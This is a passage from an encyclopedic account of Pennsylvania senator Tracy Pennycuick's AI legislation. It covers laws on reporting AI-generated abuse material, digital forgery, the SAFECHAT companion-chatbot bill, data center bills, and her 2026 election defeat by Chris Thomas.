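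The Family Support Alliance supported the bill but told senators that Act 125 had already made AI-generated CSAM reportable, because child protection law counts offenses under section 6312 as abuse. It said many mandated reporters did not know this, so the law needed to state the duty explicitly. The bill therefore mainly clarified existing law on material made by adults. It made a larger change for students, because Act 125 had not changed the exclusion for harm between children.

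The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on October 28. The committee also added parts of a proposal by Senator James Malone, a Lancaster County Democrat, about minors who spread sexually explicit material of another child.

In November, Pennycuick hosted a two-hour Senate Majority Policy Committee hearing on the bill in Trappe, Montgomery County. She said mandated reporters had "failed these students" in Lancaster County and in a similar case in Bucks County. She added that one school had allegedly contacted the offender's father but not the police. Angela Sperrazza, who heads the Attorney General's child predator section, testified that a single report could lead investigators to devices, networks and other offenders.

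Leslie Slingsby of Mission Kids, a child advocacy center, was concerned about images not based on any one real child. She said that if state law didn't cover these images, people who consumed them might still be able to work or volunteer with children.

The Capital-Star reported no objections at the hearing. Glenning wanted the bill to go further and cover suspected sexual extortion.

The Senate passed the bill 46–0 on November 19, 2025. Before the vote, Pennycuick said of the Lancaster case, "That situation underscored how quickly technology can be weaponized against children by bad actors," as Downard (2025) reported in *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee the same day it passed, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1050* (2025).

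Its provisions became law through House Bill 2474 instead. Representatives Nikki Rivera, a Lancaster County Democrat, and Kristin Marcell, a Bucks County Republican, sponsored that bill, which the House passed unanimously in May 2026 (Pennsylvania House Republicans, *Marcell, Rivera Bill Requiring Immediate Reporting of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). The final version included provisions of Pennycuick's bill and of Baker's bill on hazing (Altoona Mirror, *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing*, 2026). It won unanimous final approval in October, and Shapiro had signed it by October 26, about five weeks before the session ended (O'Mara, *Pennsylvania passes anti-hazing law after Cheltenham High School football abuse case*, 2026).

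Under the new law, mandated reporters must tell ChildLine about all CSAM they learn of, including material made by a minor, and the Department of Human Services must pass the reports to law enforcement. According to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), the law takes effect 90 days after signing, which means late January 2027.

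## Later AI bills, data centers and the 2026 election

Pennycuick's second AI law, Act 35 of 2025, addressed fraud by creating the offense of digital forgery. She introduced it as Senate Bill 649, and Governor Shapiro signed it in July 2025, about eight months after Act 125.

### Digital forgery

The law covers any "forged digital likeness", meaning a computer-generated image, video or voice recording that misrepresents how a real, identifiable person looked, spoke or behaved and is realistic enough to fool a reasonable viewer or listener. Making one is the crime of digital forgery only if the maker passes it off as genuine with intent to defraud or injure someone.

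The basic offense is a first-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to five years in prison. It becomes a third-degree felony, punishable by up to seven years, when the forgery is part of a scheme to defraud or coerce someone or to steal money or property. *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, from Gov. Josh Shapiro's office, mentions only the felony.

The governor's office gave the example of scammers who fake a grandchild's voice to trick an older adult into sending money. Using a forged voice in a scheme to defraud is digital forgery, a third-degree felony regardless of the amount, so a scammer who imitates a grandchild to beg for $1,500 in bail money has committed a felony. Pennsylvania's law on theft by deception already covered this scam, but a theft of $2,000 or less is generally a misdemeanor.

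Pennycuick called the law "my bipartisan legislation" and predicted that it would make criminals "think twice". Senator John Kane, a Democrat on her committee, also welcomed it. Its deterrent effect will depend largely on how often investigators can identify the callers. The governor's office also suggested that families agree on a code word that a caller using a cloned voice would not know.

Reports of financial exploitation of older Pennsylvanians nearly doubled between 2017 and fiscal year 2023–24, to almost 18,500. That was close to a third of all abuse reports the state Department of Aging received. The figure covers every kind of financial exploitation, so it does not show how common voice-cloning scams are.

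### The SAFECHAT Act

Pennycuick's next major AI bill was about AI companions, chatbots that simulate a human relationship with the user. She was the prime sponsor of the SAFECHAT Act (Senate Bill 1090), and her partner on the bill was Nick Miller, a Lehigh Valley Democrat. The acronym is short for "Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Chatbots and Harmful AI Technology".

Her office pointed to lawsuits in which families alleged that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's digital safety, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion, according to City & State PA's *PA lawmakers advance SAFECHAT Act to protect children from AI chatbot interactions*. A third used them for social interaction and relationships, and 34 percent of users had felt uncomfortable with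 something a companion said or did.

The bill would require companies to tell every user clearly that the companion is artificial. They would also need procedures to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to direct users who show signs of either to crisis services. According to *Senate Approves Pennycuick Measure to Protect Children from Harmful AI Chats*, from Pennycuick's office, the safeguards would also cover content encouraging violence against others.

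A company that knows a user is a minor would also have to tell the minor that the companion is not human and remind them every three hours to take a break. It would have to keep the companion from engaging in sexually explicit conduct or producing sexually explicit images. The Attorney General would enforce the act, with penalties of up to $10,000. California passed a similar law in October 2025, which also requires reminders every three hours for users known to be minors.

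When the Communications and Technology Committee approved the bill, Pennycuick said it protected children "without impeding the promise of technology to serve future generations", according to *Pennycuick, Miller Measure to Protect Children from Harmful AI Chat Interactions*, another release from her office. The full Senate then passed it 49–1 on March 17, 2026, and Attorney General Dave Sunday praised the vote. The bill went to the House, which had until the session ended on November 30 to act.

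The bill covers only chatbots designed for companionship, although people also confide in general-purpose ones. In one of the best-known chatbot lawsuits, the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT. A company could argue that the bill doesn't cover such a product, even if a user treats it as a friend.

The bill is also limited because its extra protections for minors depend on what the company knows about a user's age, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 18 might not get them. In his 2026 budget address, Shapiro asked for measures the bill lacked, including age verification and parental consent. Age checks would solve much of this problem, but they would also require adults to prove their age, often with identification or a face scan.

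Federal policy was another possible obstacle. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it called for a proposed federal law to override them. The proposal was to exempt state child-safety laws. SAFECHAT's rules for minors fit this exemption well, but its rules for all users fit less clearly. The exemption also did not stop the task force from suing, because it applied only to the proposed law.

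### The data center bill

Pennycuick wanted Pennsylvania to attract the AI industry as well as regulate it. On July 14, 2025, she and Greg Rothman, a Republican from Cumberland County, introduced Senate Bill 939 to encourage the building of data centers, which house the computers that run AI and cloud services.

The bill would have made the whole state a "Commonwealth Opportunity Zone" with lighter regulation, according to the Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Landmark Legislation Introduced to Make Pennsylvania a Leader in AI*. It would also have set up a state Office of Transformation and Opportunity and a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test new technology under relaxed rules. Rothman argued that AI was creating unprecedented demand for data centers, which would bring "good-paying jobs".

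The bill's most contentious part concerned local government. Spotlight PA (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the bill would have sped up some permits and limited how municipalities could regulate data centers. The original text, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 939* (2025), had a section headed "Uniformity of local ordinances". Developers would have faced more predictable rules, but townships would have had less power to impose stricter ones.

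Business groups favored the bill. In a memo by Amy Brinton (2026), the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry told the committee that the bill would make permitting more predictable and help the state compete for investment.

The memo is dated February 4, 2026, the day the committee amended the bill. Pennycuick's amendment removed the provisions that limited stricter rules on data centers. The committee voted 10–0, with one member not voting, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Four Democrats voted yes, including Miller and Kane.

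The amended bill still favored the industry. It kept the sandbox, and its new title included permits for "high impact data centers that have their own power", according to BillTrack50's *PA SB939*. The committee never sent it to the full Senate.

In July 2026, Spotlight PA reported that state Senator Rothman had profited from the $30 million sale of land for a data center development. The story also covers the history of his bill with Pennycuick.

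### Pennycuick's turn toward restrictions

On May 27, 2026, Pennycuick announced a plan to protect communities from unwanted data centers. "Data centers should not be forced into communities", she said in *Sen. Pennycuick to Introduce Legislation to Protect Local Communities* (2026), from her office. She also opposed building them where residents had made clear that they did not want them. Less than a year earlier, she had sponsored a bill that would have reduced local governments' power to regulate data centers.

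The plan would have created an advisory committee to monitor data centers for ten years and recommend changes to the law. It would also have had the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which regulates electric companies, set a special tariff for data centers. The tariff was meant to keep other customers from paying for the new power lines and other grid equipment that a data center can need.

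She also introduced Senate Bill 1442, which would have barred foreign control of sensitive data center infrastructure. It was part of a package that would also have required public meetings before a project could go ahead and required large projects to supply their own electricity, according to *Introduces Measure to Prohibit Foreign Entities from Controlling Data Centers*, from Sen. Tracy Pennycuick's office.

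By May, the full Senate had not voted on any of the data center bills that senators had introduced (Spotlight PA, 2026). The only data center proposal to become law with that summer's budget was a requirement to report energy use, which environmentalists called insubstantial. Lawmakers left a $2 billion tax exemption for data centers untouched (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*).

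Other politicians were moving in the same direction. Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026) reports that candidates in at least 20 competitive legislative races took positions on data centers that year and that Shapiro toughened his stance.

### The campaign against Chris Thomas

Pennycuick had no opponent in the 2026 Republican primary. In the general election, she faced Democrat Chris Thomas, a volunteer firefighter and former middle school math and science teacher, and Michael Schonewolf Jr. of the Green Party.

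Republicans led voter registration in the district by about six points, but Democrats saw the seat as one of their best chances to win control of the Senate. By mid-October, the forecaster State Navigate considered it the Republican seat most likely to flip.

Developers had proposed three data centers in the district, and all met local opposition. Two were in Limerick Township, where one planned complex would be 2.8 million square feet, about as large as the King of Prussia Mall. Chrissie Dziembowski, who lived about a mile from both sites, told WHYY that data centers were "a unifying community issue" across party lines (*How data centers could impact the control of the Pa. legislature*, 2026). The developer of the third project, in Upper Hanover Township, dropped it, citing the resistance.

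Both candidates ran as opponents of data centers and accused each other of being close to the industry. According to The Express' *Who hates data centers more?* (2026), a reprint of a Spotlight PA story, their campaigns spent about $9 million on television and digital ads and mailers from June 9 to October 19, with their parties' Senate committees paying for some of it. The total was far more than all the candidates for the seat had raised in 2022.

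In one ad, Thomas called Pennycuick "Big Tech's best buddy in Harrisburg". A progressive-aligned group said in its own ad that she had "stood with special interests driving up our costs" by backing faster permits for data centers.

She had sponsored such a bill, but it had not become law. Her amendment had removed its limits on local rules and kept its help with permits. Her later proposals had much in common with Thomas's promises. He said he would make data centers "pay their fair share", a phrase her office had used in May to describe her tariff.

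An ad attacking Thomas said "data center insiders" had "bankrolled" him. It relied on his financial disclosure forms, which showed that Gilmore & Associates, a civil engineering firm, had paid him for consulting. The firm had worked on one of Amazon's data center proposals in Bucks County.

Thomas denied working for a data center developer or taking money from one. His campaign manager, Patrick Ahern, said Thomas had done "temporary" marketing and municipal advisory work for the firm, years after it consulted on the Amazon project. The disclosure forms do not describe his work. They show that he had a paid connection to a firm with a data center client, which is much weaker evidence than "bankrolled" suggests.

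Both candidates told Spotlight PA that affordability was their top issue. But Thomas said data centers had "defined somewhat" the race, which he attributed to public feeling against technology companies and worries about the cost of living.

### The result

Thomas won on November 3 with 63,073 votes (54.3 percent) to Pennycuick's 50,875 (43.8 percent). Schonewolf received 2,134 (1.8 percent). Pennycuick received about 12,000 fewer votes than in 2022, when she beat Democrat Jill Dennin. Thomas received about 5,000 more than Dennin had.

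Her defeat was much heavier than those of the other three Republican senators who lost their seats.

| District | Defeated Republican | Winning Democrat | Margin in votes | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | Frank Farry | Eileen Hartnett Albillar | 2,625 | 2.2 |
| 16th | Jarrett Coleman | Mark Pinsley | 3,221 | 2.6 |
| 24th | Tracy Pennycuick | Chris Thomas | 12,198 | 10.5 |
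| 40th | Rosemary Brown | Brian Wrightson | 3,009 | 3.1 |

Wrightson called data centers the biggest issue in northeastern Pennsylvania, and Pinsley and Hartnett Albillar put them among the top issues in their districts, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Disgust with data centers played huge role in state Senate flip* (2026). These are the winners' explanations, and they concern districts other than Pennycuick's.

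The vote totals alone do not show how much data centers contributed to Pennycuick's defeat, as opposed to the cost of living, the national mood or the candidates themselves. Data centers dominated the advertising, and her early support for the industry gave Thomas an obvious target. But 2026 was a strong year for Democrats across the state. Shapiro easily won re-election, and his party gained at least eight seats in the House. Rothman, the lead sponsor of the data center bill, kept his seat with 56.9 percent of the vote, though in a different part of the state.

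Republicans held the Senate 27–23 before the election. Democrats won a 26–24 majority but lost the Lancaster County seat of James Malone, who had contributed to Pennycuick's bill on reporting abuse material. The party will control both chambers and the governor's office for the first time since 1993, Cruz and Morgan reported.

The Sun-Gazette expected Jay Costa of Allegheny County to become president pro tempore when the new session begins in January 2027. Costa complained that the Republican Senate had failed to act on more than 200 bills the House had passed in the previous two years. With the change of majority, a Democrat will also chair the Communications and Technology Committee.
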